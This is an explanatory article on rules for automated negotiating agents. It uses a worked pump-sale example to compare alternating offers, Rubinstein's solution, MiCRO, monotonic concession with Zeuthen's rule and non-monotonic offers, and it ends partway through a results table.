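# Negotiation protocols for automated agents: which rules suit which conditions

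## Protocols, strategies and the measures used to judge them

In automated negotiation, computer programs called agents exchange proposals on behalf of people or organisations with different interests, trying to find an agreement that all of them will accept. Computer scientists have built such agents since the 1980s and borrowed much of their theory from economics. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings modelled British Telecom's procedure for quoting the price of a customer's network, with agents for the sales, design and legal departments bargaining over the work each did for the others. In *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), Vente, Kimmig and colleagues report growing use of automated negotiation in online commerce and electricity distribution.

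Whoever runs a marketplace, or connects the systems of two firms, has to set the rules under which the agents bargain. They can make the agents take turns, forbid them to withdraw a concession, bring in a mediator or hold an auction. The choice affects whether the agents agree, how soon, and who gains. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, concluded that no technique is best everywhere, so the more practical question is which rules suit which conditions.

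### Public rules and private choices

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent needs a pump and a supplier's sales agent has one to sell. They must agree on a price, from €1,000 to €1,400 in steps of €100, and a delivery date one, two or three weeks away. The buyer makes the first offer, and every offer names both a price and a date. The other side then accepts, makes a counter-offer or leaves. If neither side has accepted or left after twenty offers, the negotiation ends without a sale.

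These rules make up the protocol, which defines who may do what, when, and what counts as agreement. This one is a version of the alternating offers protocol. An agent's strategy is its private way of choosing moves within the protocol. The buyer's strategy covers how much it asks for at first, how fast it concedes and whether it will pay more for an earlier date. The buyer can change its strategy without telling the seller, but the protocol prevents it from taking two turns in a row.

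For Jennings and colleagues, a protocol covers the types of participant, the states a negotiation can be in, the events that move it between states, and the messages each participant may send in each state. Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, also include whether agreements are enforceable and whether the negotiation has a finite horizon.

Some protocols make it easy to choose a strategy. In a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Agents making alternating offers have no such rule to follow, and the one with the better reasoning tends to get the better deal. Results from experiments on protocols like this therefore always depend on both the protocol and the particular strategies the experimenters ran.

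### Outcomes and what they are worth

An issue is a matter the agents must settle. The outcome space is the set of all possible agreements, each of which has one value for every issue, so the pump sale has 5 × 3 = 15 outcomes. The space grows quickly as issues are added, and ten issues with five values each give nearly ten million outcomes.

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The most common way to compute it is to score each issue separately, multiply each score by a weight for that issue's importance, and add the results. Suppose a buyer gives price a weight of 0.4 and delivery 0.6, because its production line has stopped, while the seller gives price 0.8 and delivery 0.2. Each issue's score rises in even steps from 0 for the agent's worst value to 1 for its best. A price of €1,300 with delivery in one week then gives the buyer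 a utility of 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7 and the seller 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

An agent's reservation value is the utility it gets if there is no agreement, so it has no reason to accept a deal worth less. The buyer's is 0.5, because it could rent a pump instead, and the seller's is 0.2, because it could wait for another customer.

Delay can also reduce an agreement's value. The discount factor is the share of that value kept after each round of delay. At 0.9, an agreement delayed by three rounds keeps 0.9³, or about 73%, of its value. Vente and colleagues instead measure time as a fraction of the whole negotiation, so their discount factor is the share of value left at the deadline.

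Under incomplete information, agents do not know each other's utilities, reservation values or deadlines. If the buyer knew how little the seller cared about the date, it would insist on one week and bargain only over price. Because it does not, it has to guess the seller's priorities from the offers it receives. One way to model this uncertainty, described by Lin and Kraus, is to assume that the opponent belongs to one of several possible types.

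Theorists predict behaviour under a protocol by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Jennings and colleagues cite a warning by the game theorist Ken Binmore that a slight change in the rules can invalidate such predictions, and they add that the best strategy in theory often takes too much computation to find. Lin and Kraus point to evidence that people do not play equilibrium strategies.

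### Measures of a good result

Lin and Kraus do not name a single test of a good negotiator, because an agent might do well by earning the most for itself, raising the combined payoff or reaching agreement most often. Protocols are hard to judge for the same reason. The table gives five of the fifteen possible pump sales.

| Outcome | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Social welfare | Nash product | Pareto optimal |
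|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,200, 1 week | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.06 | yes |
| €1,300, 1 week | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.08 | yes |
| €1,400, 1 week | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.06 | yes |
| €1,200, 2 weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| €1,400, 2 weeks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | none (buyer refuses) | yes |

Social welfare is the sum of the agents' utilities, and it is highest at €1,400 with delivery in one week. The Nash product multiplies the agents' gains over their reservation values. It is highest at €1,300 and one week, where gains of 0.2 and 0.4 give a product of 0.08, so that outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. Someone who wanted equal utilities would choose the midpoint on both issues, €1,200 and two weeks, but both agents prefer €1,300 and one week.

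An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change can improve it for one agent without making another worse off. All the outcomes except the midpoint meet this test, including €1,400 and two weeks, which the buyer would refuse because renting is better. Pareto optimality is therefore useful for detecting waste, but it doesn't determine how the agents should divide what they save.

Rescaling an agent's utility also affects the sum and the product differently. Vente and colleagues note that an agent whose utility function is multiplied by ten makes the same decisions but appears to perform far better. If only the buyer's utility were rescaled this way, the lowest prices would look best for social welfare, but the ranking by Nash product would not change. For negotiations with more parties, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses the product partly because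 it favours outcomes in which no player ends up with nothing.

Definitions of the Nash product vary, however. Vente and colleagues multiply the utilities without subtracting reservation values. Under their formula, €1,400 and one week scores 0.48, while €1,300 and one week scores 0.42, so the "Nash solution" moves by €100. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when both reservation values are zero.

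Social welfare is a much less informative measure when the parties negotiate only over price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargaining agents, defines the buyer's utility as the most it would pay minus the price, and the seller's as the price minus the least it would take. Social welfare is the sum of these utilities, so the price cancels out. If the buyer would pay up to €1,400 and the seller would take as little as €1,000, every deal between those limits creates €400 of welfare, and the measure shows only whether they made a deal. The Nash product does vary with the price and is largest at the midpoint, €1,200.

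The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Used alone, it can favour protocols that produce worse deals. For example, one protocol might always lead to €1,200 and two weeks, while another leads to €1,400 and one week in 80% of negotiations and to no sale in the rest. The first has an agreement rate of 100% and social welfare of 1.0. The second has a lower agreement rate, 80%, but its average welfare is higher, at 1.26 if a failed negotiation leaves the agents with their reservation values, or 1.12 if the evaluator counts failure as zero. Faratin and colleagues counted failure as zero. They found that this gave a failed negotiation the same score as a deal at an agent's limit, so they also reported averages over successful deals only.

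Speed is the time or the number of rounds until agreement. The number of messages is a separate measure, which matters most where bandwidth is scarce or each message requires heavy computation. Neither reflects the quality of the deal, as Vente and colleagues point out, though a discount factor puts speed and quality on one scale. With a factor of 0.9 per round, the highest social welfare in the table falls from 1.4 to about 1.02 if the deal arrives three rounds late. That is less than the 1.2 the agents would get by settling at once on €1,200 and one week.

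The private information that agents reveal is harder to measure. Every offer reveals something. For example, a seller that holds its price but readily brings forward the date shows which issue it cares about. Some protocols use cryptography to limit what agents reveal. In one protocol, used as a baseline in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), each agent splits its utility for a tentative agreement into two numbers that look random but add up to the true value, and sends one number to each of two mediators. Each mediator adds up the numbers it receives, and the two totals together give the social welfare without showing any individual utility. The tentative agreements and the social welfare remain visible at every step. This would be a serious weakness with only two agents, because either one could subtract its own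 utility from the social welfare and learn the other's.

Most of these measures also require the evaluator to know everyone's utilities, which is easy in a simulation, where the experimenter wrote them, but rarely possible in a real market. Other common measures judge strategies rather than protocols. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists the average utility an agent achieves and its robustness against opponents that try to exploit it. A high score on either doesn't necessarily mean that the protocol is good.

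### Conceding as time runs out

The best-known family of strategies ties concession to the clock. An agent starts with a high target utility, lowers it as time passes, and proposes or accepts only outcomes that meet the current target. Faratin and colleagues wrote the rule for the value of a single issue such as price. Applied to utility, with a target that starts at 1 and ends at the reservation value r when the deadline T arrives, it reads:

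target(t) = 1 − (1 − r) × (t/T)^(1/β)

The parameter β sets the shape of the curve. When β is 1, the target falls in a straight line. When β is below 1, the target barely moves until late and then drops sharply. An agent that concedes this way is called "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it. When β is above 1, the target falls quickly at the start, and the agent is called a "conceder". Halfway to the deadline, a pump buyer with β = 0.2 still aims for 0.98, which only the lowest price combined with the earliest date can provide. A buyer with β = 1 aims for 0.75. A buyer with β = 5 aims for 0.56 and would already pay €1,400 for delivery in one week.

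In the pump example, the agents' strategies affect both the time of agreement and the price, even under the same protocol. The figures here assume that turns are short and that the agents propose an outcome meeting both targets as soon as one exists. Two Boulware agents with β = 0.2 agree after about 90% of the available time, and two conceders with β = 5 agree after about 8%. Both pairs settle on €1,300 and one week. The price falls to €1,200 if a Boulware buyer meets a conceding seller, and rises to €1,400 if a conceding buyer meets a Boulware seller.

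In simulated price negotiations with long deadlines, Faratin and colleagues found that tactics that conceded at a roughly steady rate did best on average, although they had expected stubborn "Boulware" agents to win. The simulations paired a client with a server and matched nine families of tactics against one another. Some tactics were driven by time, some by the length of the exchange and some by imitation of the opponent. Boulware agents earned high utility from the deals they made but made markedly fewer of them. They also sent the most messages, and once the experimenters charged for each message, they fell behind even the agents that conceded quickly. The Boulware agents in this test were extreme, hardly changing their offers for most of the negotiation, and versions that conceded more steadily did better.

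The same experiment accidentally tested a protocol rule, that the client always makes the first offer. Clients at first did better than servers using the same tactics. Part of the gap came from the arithmetic of the imitating tactics, and the experimenters traced the rest to this rule. A conceder comes down almost to its limit within one tick of the clock, so the server's opening offer, one tick after the client's, was already generous. When the experimenters chose the first mover at random, the gap disappeared.

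### GENIUS, NegMAS and the ANAC competition

Many later experiments use shared software and agents written for the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run since 2010. GENIUS is a Java platform on which researchers specify a domain (a set of issues and a private utility function for each party) and run sessions between agents that others have submitted. NegMAS is a newer framework for building agents and running tournaments. According to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), ANAC began with 7 participants and has had more than 850 over sixteen editions. Time-dependent concession is common among the entries. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* reports similar behaviour at ANAC, where Agent K won in 2010.

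Both leagues of the 2025 competition ran on NegMAS. In one, agents negotiated a series of two-party deals, and the organisers evaluated them by individual utility and distance from the Nash solution. In the other, agents bought materials and sold goods in a simulated supply chain, and the organisers ranked them by profit.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes GENIUS and ANAC as the closest the field has to a common benchmark, but objects that each session is an isolated encounter in which the number of rivals on the same side does not vary systematically. A further limit for the study of protocols is that a league's organisers set the rules and the entrants supply the strategies, so its rankings show which agents do well under those rules but not how they would do under others.

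## Alternating offers between two agents

The alternating offers protocol (AOP) is the standard set of rules for two negotiating agents, and the pump sale used a version of it. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, describes AOP as a formal version of haggling and finds that most research on negotiation without a mediator looks for good strategies under AOP or its variants. Far fewer researchers have asked whether agents should use it.

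### The rules, move by move

Each offer proposes a complete outcome, and the other agent accepts it, leaves the negotiation or makes a counter-offer. A counter-offer rejects the previous offer and swaps the agents' roles. Limits on time or the number of offers are optional.

An agent can accept only the latest offer. Suppose the pump buyer offers €1,200 with delivery in one week and the seller counters with €1,400. The seller can no longer accept the €1,200 offer. To return to it, the seller has to propose the same terms itself on its next turn, and the buyer may refuse them. The basic protocol also lets an agent repeat an offer any number of times, or ask for more than it did last time.

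### Rubinstein's solution for an unlimited horizon

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two rational agents would do under these rules if there were no deadline. In his model they divide a fixed amount, such as the €400 between the most a buyer would pay for a pump (€1,400) and the least the seller would take (€1,000). They can name any price, each knows the other's preferences, and both have the same discount factor d < 1 per round.

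An ordinary equilibrium does not narrow down the result, because threats can support any split. Suppose the buyer always refuses deals that give it less than €396 of the €400. The seller's best reply is to settle for €4, and neither agent then gains by changing its strategy alone. But the buyer could lose by carrying out its threat. If d is 0.9 and the seller offers it €380, refusing can bring it at most €400 a round later, which is worth only €360 now. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is its best choice at every point the negotiation might reach, so that no agent relies on an empty threat.

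Suppose that in such an equilibrium whichever agent makes the offer keeps a share x of the money.

1. An agent that refuses an offer makes the next one and keeps x then, which is worth dx now.
2. It therefore accepts any share of at least dx and refuses anything less.
3. The proposer has no reason to give away more than dx, so it keeps x = 1 − dx.

Solving for x gives the proposer 1/(1 + d) and the responder d/(1 + d). The proposer gains nothing by asking for more, because the responder would refuse and propose next, leaving the first agent with d/(1 + d) a round later, which is worth d²/(1 + d) now. The agents therefore agree on the first offer.

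This calculation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. To rule out other equilibria, let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder that refuses gets at least m in the next round, so it never accepts less than dm, and M is at most 1 − dm. It also gets at most M in the next round, so it always accepts more than dM, and m is at least 1 − dM. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

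| Discount factor per round | First proposer's share | Responder's share | Price if the buyer goes first | Price if the seller goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | €1,133 | €1,267 |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% | €1,189 | €1,211 |
| 0.99 | 50.3% | 49.7% | €1,199 | €1,201 |

With d = 0.9, a buyer that goes first keeps about €210.50 and gives the seller €189.50. The seller could refuse and take €210.50 in the next round, but the delay would reduce its value to €189.50, so the seller accepts. With d = 0.5, each round of delay halves the value of the deal, so the buyer can keep two thirds of the €400.

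The discount factor d applies to each round, so its value depends on how quickly the agents exchange offers as well as how quickly the deal loses value. If a deal loses half its value each day and the agents make one offer a day, d is 0.5 and the price differs by €133 depending on which agent moves first. If they make one offer an hour, d rises to about 0.97 and the difference shrinks to about €6. The difference would usually be negligible between programs that reply in milliseconds.

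The effect of unequal patience doesn't disappear in the same way. When the first proposer has discount factor d₁ and the other agent d₂, the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). Suppose the buyer's production line has stopped, so its factor is 0.5, while the seller's is 0.9. The buyer gets 18% of the money if it goes first and 9% if it goes second, so the seller takes most of it either way.

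### What the result assumes

The argument for a single equilibrium requires that agents lose something by delaying. If d were exactly 1, the argument would yield only M − m ≤ M − m, which is true of any M and m. The outcome also depends on the form of the loss. Rubinstein also considered agents that each lose a fixed amount per round. In that case, the agent with the smaller loss takes everything if it goes first. If it goes second, the other agent keeps only an amount equal to that smaller loss.

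The agents must also be able to divide the money finely, which software agents often cannot do. Suppose d is 0.9 but prices move in steps of €100, and both agents insist on €1,300, which gives the buyer €100 and the seller €300. If the buyer offers €1,200, the seller would gain €200 by accepting, but waiting a round for €1,300 is worth €270 to it, so it refuses. If the seller asks for €1,400, the buyer would gain nothing by accepting and €90 by waiting, so it refuses too. A price of €1,300 is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, whoever goes first. The same reasoning works for each of the other four prices, so the theory no longer predicts which price the agents will agree on.

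The assumption that agents know each other's preferences fails more often than any other. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied haggling over more than 25 million eBay listings. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, as models with full information predict, but most ended in a delayed deal or no deal, which fits models in which each side has private information. Buyers and sellers also conceded gradually in response to each other and tended to split the difference between the last two offers, which neither kind of model explains.

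A deadline changes the analysis as well, because the agents can then reason backwards from the last offer.

### Why designers choose it

AOP needs no third party, so two firms can run it by sending messages to each other, without finding a mediator they both trust or telling anyone their preferences. It is also simple to implement. Mohammad points out that the latest message alone shows whether the negotiation has ended and whether it ended in agreement, so neither side needs to store earlier offers to check this.

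The protocol follows the way people bargain, so owners can easily understand what their agents are doing, and people can negotiate against an agent without learning new rules. Researchers can also test new strategies against a large stock of existing ones. Entrants to ANAC alone have written hundreds, and many are available in GENIUS and NegMAS.

Mohammad also sees this abundance as a symptom of the protocol's main weakness. Nobody has found a general strategy for AOP that is an equilibrium and reaches a fair, Pareto-optimal deal whenever a mutually beneficial one exists. Rubinstein's solution does not provide one, because when preferences are private, an agent has to plan for every set of preferences its opponent might have, and the resulting game is enormous, often infinite. Designers therefore use rules of thumb and test them on a selection of scenarios. A firm that adopts AOP also has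 to find a good strategy, with little assurance about how it will perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

The first-mover advantage is a smaller problem. It fades as rounds get shorter, and an operator can choose the opening agent at random, as Faratin and colleagues did when the advantage distorted their simulations. Random choice makes the rule fair on average, but the agent that opens still has the advantage in any single sale.

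### Stalling and unexplored deals

AOP can also reward an agent for stalling. Many agents lower their demands as the deadline approaches, whatever the other side does, so an opponent can get a better offer by repeating its own. Rubinstein's agents lose value with every round they wait, but an agent that faces only a deadline loses nothing until the deadline is close, when its main risk is that the other side is stalling too.

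Mohammad cites evaluations in which more than 75% of offers were repeats. In the pump sale, a Boulware buyer with β = 0.2 would repeat one offer for the first 72% of the available time, because its target stays above 0.9 until then and only one of the fifteen outcomes, €1,000 with delivery in one week, is worth more than that to it. The 75% figure needs some caution because it comes from Mohammad's own earlier work, which introduced TAU, a rival protocol that restricts repetition. The figure also depends partly on the strategies tested, and a small outcome space with a long deadline would produce many repeats even if no agent were stalling on purpose.

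Another weakness is that any offer becomes binding if the other agent accepts it. Suppose the buyer suspects that the seller cares mainly about price. The buyer could test this by offering €1,400 for delivery in one week, but the seller might accept at once, leaving the buyer with a utility of 0.6 when it could perhaps have had 0.7 at €1,300. It would be safer for the buyer to propose only outcomes it would be glad to get, but it would then learn less about the seller. If both agents are this careful, they may never discuss an outcome that would suit them both.

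To soften this problem, some versions of the protocol give an agent a last chance to withdraw its offer after the other agent accepts it. Mohammad thinks this veto reduces the problem but knows of no rigorous way to show that it eliminates the problem. The veto also makes AOP less simple, because acceptance no longer makes a deal final.

### MiCRO

One strategy goes some way towards answering the complaint about guarantees. Dave de Jonge introduced it in 2022 under the name MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. It does not try to learn the opponent's preferences and has no parameters to tune. As *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* sets out, it works like this:

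1. Before the negotiation, the agent lists every outcome from best to worst for itself. It needs only this ranking, so its owner does not have to put a number on each outcome.
2. On its turn, the agent compares the number of different offers it has made with the number it has received. If it has not made more than its opponent, it proposes the next outcome on its list.
3. If it has made more, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It also does this when the next outcome on the list is worth less than its reservation value.
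4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst outcome it is currently willing to propose, provided that the offer also meets its reservation value.

The table shows two MiCRO agents negotiating the pump sale, with the buyer going first. If an agent values two outcomes equally, it lists the one with the better price for itself first. The "needs" columns give the lowest utility each agent would accept at each step.

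| Round | Buyer's offer | Worth to seller | Seller needs | Seller's offer | Worth to buyer | Buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000, 1 week | 0.0 | 1.0 | €1,400, 3 weeks | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | €1,100, 1 week | 0.2 | 0.9 | €1,400, 2 weeks | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | €1,200, 1 week | 0.4 | 0.8 | €1,400, 1 week | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | €1,000, 2 weeks | 0.1 | 0.8 | €1,300, 3 weeks | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | €1,300, 1 week | 0.6 | 0.7 | €1,300, 2 weeks | 0.4 | 0.6 |
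| 6 | €1,100, 2 weeks | 0.3 | 0.6 | €1,300, 1 week | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The buyer accepts the seller's sixth offer, €1,300 with delivery in one week, which is the Nash bargaining solution. The seller had refused the same terms one round earlier, when its target was still 0.7.

Two MiCRO agents cannot settle on an outcome if another is better for both of them. The better outcome would be higher on both agents' lists, so each would reach it before being willing to settle for the worse one. The first agent to reach it would propose it, and the other might refuse. When the second agent reached it and proposed it, the first would accept, because it had already offered the same terms.

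According to Mohammad, MiCRO guarantees agreement, Pareto optimality and "a sense of fairness" in balanced scenarios, in which the agents can reach a deal after making almost the same number of concessions each. The pump sale is balanced because the agreed outcome is fifth on the buyer's list and sixth on the seller's.

The negotiation stops being balanced if another customer offers the seller a deal worth 0.75. The seller will then propose only four outcomes, and only one of them, €1,400 with delivery in one week, also beats the buyer's reservation value. That outcome is third on the seller's list but seventh on the buyer's. The seller proposes it in round 3, but the buyer still needs 0.7 and rejects it. After round 4 the seller has nothing new to offer. The buyer makes its fifth offer, gets no new concession in return and stops conceding too. Both then repeat old offers until time runs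 out, although a deal at €1,400 would have left both better off than no deal. A buyer that lowered its target linearly from 1 to 0.5 would have been willing to take the €1,400 once 80% of the time had passed.

The fairness is limited too, because MiCRO counts concessions but does not measure their size. One agent may lose a tenth of its utility by moving one place down its list, while the other loses nothing by doing the same. The order in which an agent lists equally good outcomes can also affect the result. If the buyer in the table had listed the higher-priced of two such outcomes first, it would have proposed €1,400 for one week in round 6, and the seller would have accepted.

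MiCRO removes the reward for stalling, since an opponent that only repeats its offers gets no further concessions. *MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022) reports that opponents can hardly exploit the strategy, but that it cannot exploit weaker opponents either. But a seller that somehow knew the preferences of a buyer using MiCRO could still exploit it by making a string of new offers with late delivery. The buyer would be sure to refuse them all, yet would answer each with a real concession. In the pump sale, the seller could make four such offers, refuse the buyer's offer of €1,300 for one week and then propose €1,400 for one week, which the buyer would by then accept. The proof that MiCRO is optimal compares it only with strategies that meet a consistency condition, and it applies only to certain kinds of scenario.

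Competition results are consistent with this. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, which extends the strategy to three or more agents, reports that MiCRO came ninth of 19 at ANAC in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis found that MiCRO formed the best empirical equilibrium among the 2022 entries. In an empirical equilibrium, an agent whose opponents all use the strategy cannot do better by switching to another submitted strategy. The ninth place is probably due in part to the scoring, because ranking by average results favours agents that can exploit weak entrants.

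De Jonge concluded that if an agent that learns nothing about its opponent can match or beat elaborate ones, the scenarios researchers traditionally use at ANAC may be too simple to show what opponent modelling is worth. De Jonge offers MiCRO as a benchmark for judging scenarios and other strategies, and does not recommend it for practical use. The conditions for its optimality proof typically hold in the competition, so its results there are little evidence of how it would do in lopsided negotiations like the one with the rival customer.

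## Rules that restrict which offers an agent may make

The alternating-offers protocol lets agents repeat offers or withdraw concessions, so any limits on this, such as MiCRO's, have to come from their strategies. A designer can instead build limits into the protocol by forbidding agents to withdraw concessions or by restricting how they repeat offers.

### A duty to concede

The best-known protocol of this kind is the monotonic concession protocol for two agents. Its inventors, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, summarise it in a few lines, and Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, gives the exact rules:

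1. In every round both agents make an offer at the same time. The first offers can be any outcome.
2. From the second round on, an agent either concedes, by making a new offer that is better for the other agent than its last one, or stands still and repeats its last offer.
3. The agents agree as soon as one of them offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for itself. If both do so in the same round, a coin toss decides between the two offers.
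4. If both stand still in the same round, the negotiation ends in conflict and each agent gets its reservation value.

Neither agent moves first, so neither has a first-mover advantage. The negotiation must also end, even without a deadline, because every round after the first requires at least one concession and the number of possible concessions is limited. In the pump sale, six outcomes are acceptable to both agents, and within these the agents can make at most nine concessions between them.

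Stalling is much riskier than under alternating offers. An agent can still refuse to concede while the other concedes, but if the other stops conceding too, neither has a later round in which to make a concession.

### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

An agent under this protocol has to decide in each round whether to concede and by how much. The usual answer comes from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who proposed in 1930 that the agent with more to lose from a conflict should give way. Zeuthen measured an agent's willingness to risk conflict as

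risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer

where each gain is the utility above the agent's reservation value. The numerator is what the agent loses by accepting the other's terms, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. An agent following Zeuthen's strategy opens with its best outcome. It then concedes whenever its risk is no higher than the other agent's, by just enough to make the other's risk the lower of the two.

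In the pump sale, the outcomes that matter all have delivery in one week. At €1,100 the buyer gains 0.4 over its reservation value and the seller gains nothing. At €1,200 the buyer gains 0.3 and the seller 0.2, at €1,300 the buyer gains 0.2 and the seller 0.4, and at €1,400 the buyer gains 0.1 and the seller 0.6.

| Round | Buyer's offer | Seller's offer | Buyer's risk | Seller's risk | Who must concede |
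|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,100 | €1,400 | 0.75 | 1.00 | buyer |
| 2 | €1,300 | €1,400 | 0.50 | 0.33 | seller |
| 3 | €1,300 | €1,300 | – | – | agreement |

The buyer skips €1,200 in round 2 because that offer would leave both agents' risks at 0.67, which is not enough to require the seller to concede next. The agents settle on €1,300, the Nash bargaining solution.

John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this measure. In round 1 the buyer can accept €1,400 and get 0.1 for certain, or hold out for 0.4 and get nothing if the seller refuses for good. Holding out has the higher expected value only if the chance of a final refusal is below 0.75, which is the buyer's risk figure. Harsanyi showed that Zeuthen's rule follows if both agents reason this way, follow identical strategies, can estimate each other's chance of refusing, and are no less likely to refuse when they have more to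 lose by accepting.

The agent that must concede is always the one whose own offer has the smaller Nash product. To see why, suppose the buyer's offer brings gains of b to the buyer and s to the seller, while the seller's offer brings b′ and s′. The buyer's risk is 1 − b′/b and the seller's is 1 − s/s′. The buyer must concede when its risk is lower or equal, which happens when b′/b ≥ s/s′, or equivalently b′s′ ≥ bs.

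To shift the burden of conceding, an agent has to make an offer with a larger product than the other agent's. Proposing the outcome with the largest product is enough, so an agent never has to concede beyond it. Once one agent has proposed that outcome, the other's offer has the smaller product in every later round, so the other has to keep conceding until they agree.

### The last step

The exception is a tie. Suppose the agents negotiate only over price, the buyer would pay up to €1,300, the seller would accept as little as €1,000, and prices move in steps of €100. After one concession each, the buyer offers €1,100 and the seller asks for €1,200. Each offer gives one agent a gain of €200 and the other €100, so the products of the gains are equal and Zeuthen's strategy requires both agents to concede. The buyer then offers €1,200 and the seller asks for €1,100. A coin toss decides between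 these prices, and each agent gains €150 on average.

But one concession would have been enough. A seller that expects the buyer to concede can stand still and get €200 for certain. If the buyer reasons the same way, both stand still and get nothing. In the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) compares this to the game of chicken. Agents can restore an equilibrium by choosing at random, with each standing still with probability 1/3 in this case. The talks would then fail one time in nine, and the average gain would drop from €150 to about €133.

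Rosenschein and Zlotkin also described a simpler protocol that avoids the problem. Each agent submits one proposal, the proposal with the larger Nash product wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. An agent can do no better than to propose its favorite among the outcomes with the largest product. The protocol takes one round and is stable and efficient. Endriss nevertheless studies the longer protocol because it resembles how people negotiate, and asks in the slides why anyone would agree to use the short one.

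### What the agents have to know

Both versions depend on each agent knowing the other's utilities. An agent may need this knowledge even to make a legal offer. Suppose the seller goes from €1,400 and one week to €1,300 and two weeks. Its own utility falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so it might think it has conceded, but the buyer's utility also falls, from 0.6 to 0.4, which breaks the rule. The buyer can detect the violation from its own preferences, but the seller could have avoided it only by knowing the buyer's.

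The difficulty is smaller when price is the only issue, because a seller knows that any lower price is a concession and can obey the protocol without further information. It still can't follow Zeuthen's strategy, which requires knowing the buyer's limit to calculate the buyer's risk. If the seller guesses wrongly and neither agent concedes, they lose a deal that they might have found a few rounds later under alternating offers.

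Asking agents to declare their private information gives them a reason to lie. In an example from Endriss's slides, two postal workers, Ann and Bob, each have letters for the same two addresses, which are in different directions from the post office at distances of 2 and 1. Alone, each would walk 6. If they share the work, one walks 4 and the other walks 2. Both ways of assigning the trips have the same Nash product, so a coin toss decides who gets the short one. If Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, his declared workload is only 4, so he would appear to gain nothing from taking the long trip. The only arrangement that seems to benefit both workers then gives him the short trip, and he delivers the hidden letter on that trip.

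A different restriction on offers can remove this incentive. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that agents never gain by lying in concave domains, where an extra task adds no more work for an agent that already has more to do, provided that they use all-or-nothing deals. In such a deal, a lottery decides which agent does all the work. If Ann and Bob are honest, each has a 50% chance of walking 6, for an average of 3. If Bob hides the letter, the deal with the largest apparent Nash product gives him only a one-in-three chance of doing everything. But when Ann does the work instead, he still has to walk 2 to deliver the hidden letter, so his average rises to about 3.33. The proof doesn't extend to the broader class of subadditive domains, where doing two sets of tasks together takes no more work than doing them separately. They found that an agent in these domains can often gain by inventing tasks.

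### Letting agents take concessions back

The rule against backtracking makes sense if an agent's valuations stay the same, but it can force the agent to leave if they change during the talks. Suppose a pump is worth €50 less to a buyer with every round, and the buyer has just offered €1,200, the most it would pay. One round later, the pump is worth €1,150. Repeating the offer would risk a loss and the rule forbids a lower one, so the buyer has to leave even if the seller would have taken €1,100.

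*Non-Monotonic-Offers Bargaining Protocol* (Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva, 2004) compares two forms of alternating offers over a price. In one, buyers can only hold or raise their offers and sellers can only hold or lower theirs, while the other lets agents move in either direction. The agents do not know each other's limits, deadlines or strategies, and their own limits can change over time.

The theoretical argument for the freer rule is that rational agents do at least as well under it. An agent that can raise or lower its demands can always choose the offer with the highest expected gain, while one bound by the stricter rule can do so only when that offer is a concession. The argument is convincing for a single agent facing an opponent whose behaviour doesn't change. It is weaker for a rule that applies to both sides, because an agent may lose more from its opponent's new freedom than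 it gains from its own.

Letting agents withdraw offers can also change when they settle. Suppose the item is losing value for both agents, and both know that the buyer has the earlier deadline. If concessions are final, the seller does best to wait for the buyer's deadline and take whatever profitable offer it then gets. If the buyer can withdraw offers, it can start high and lower its price as its valuation falls, which gives the seller a reason to accept sooner.

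To test the rules on less rational agents, Winoto and colleagues generated 100 pairs of changing limits. Both agents' limits started between $50 and $85 and rose in steps of $5 to $100, so sellers, not buyers, risked getting stuck. Sellers opened at $100 to $120 and buyers at $30 to $50. Agents changed their offers by $1 to $5 at a time, and a negotiation could last up to 99 periods. In the first experiment, which had 480,000 trials, the agents conceded by random amounts and ignored each other's concessions. The surplus in the table is the combined gain of buyer and seller, counting failed negotiations as zero.

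| Seller's behaviour | May raise its price? | Average surplus | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks for less than $100 | no | $6.66 | 94.9% |
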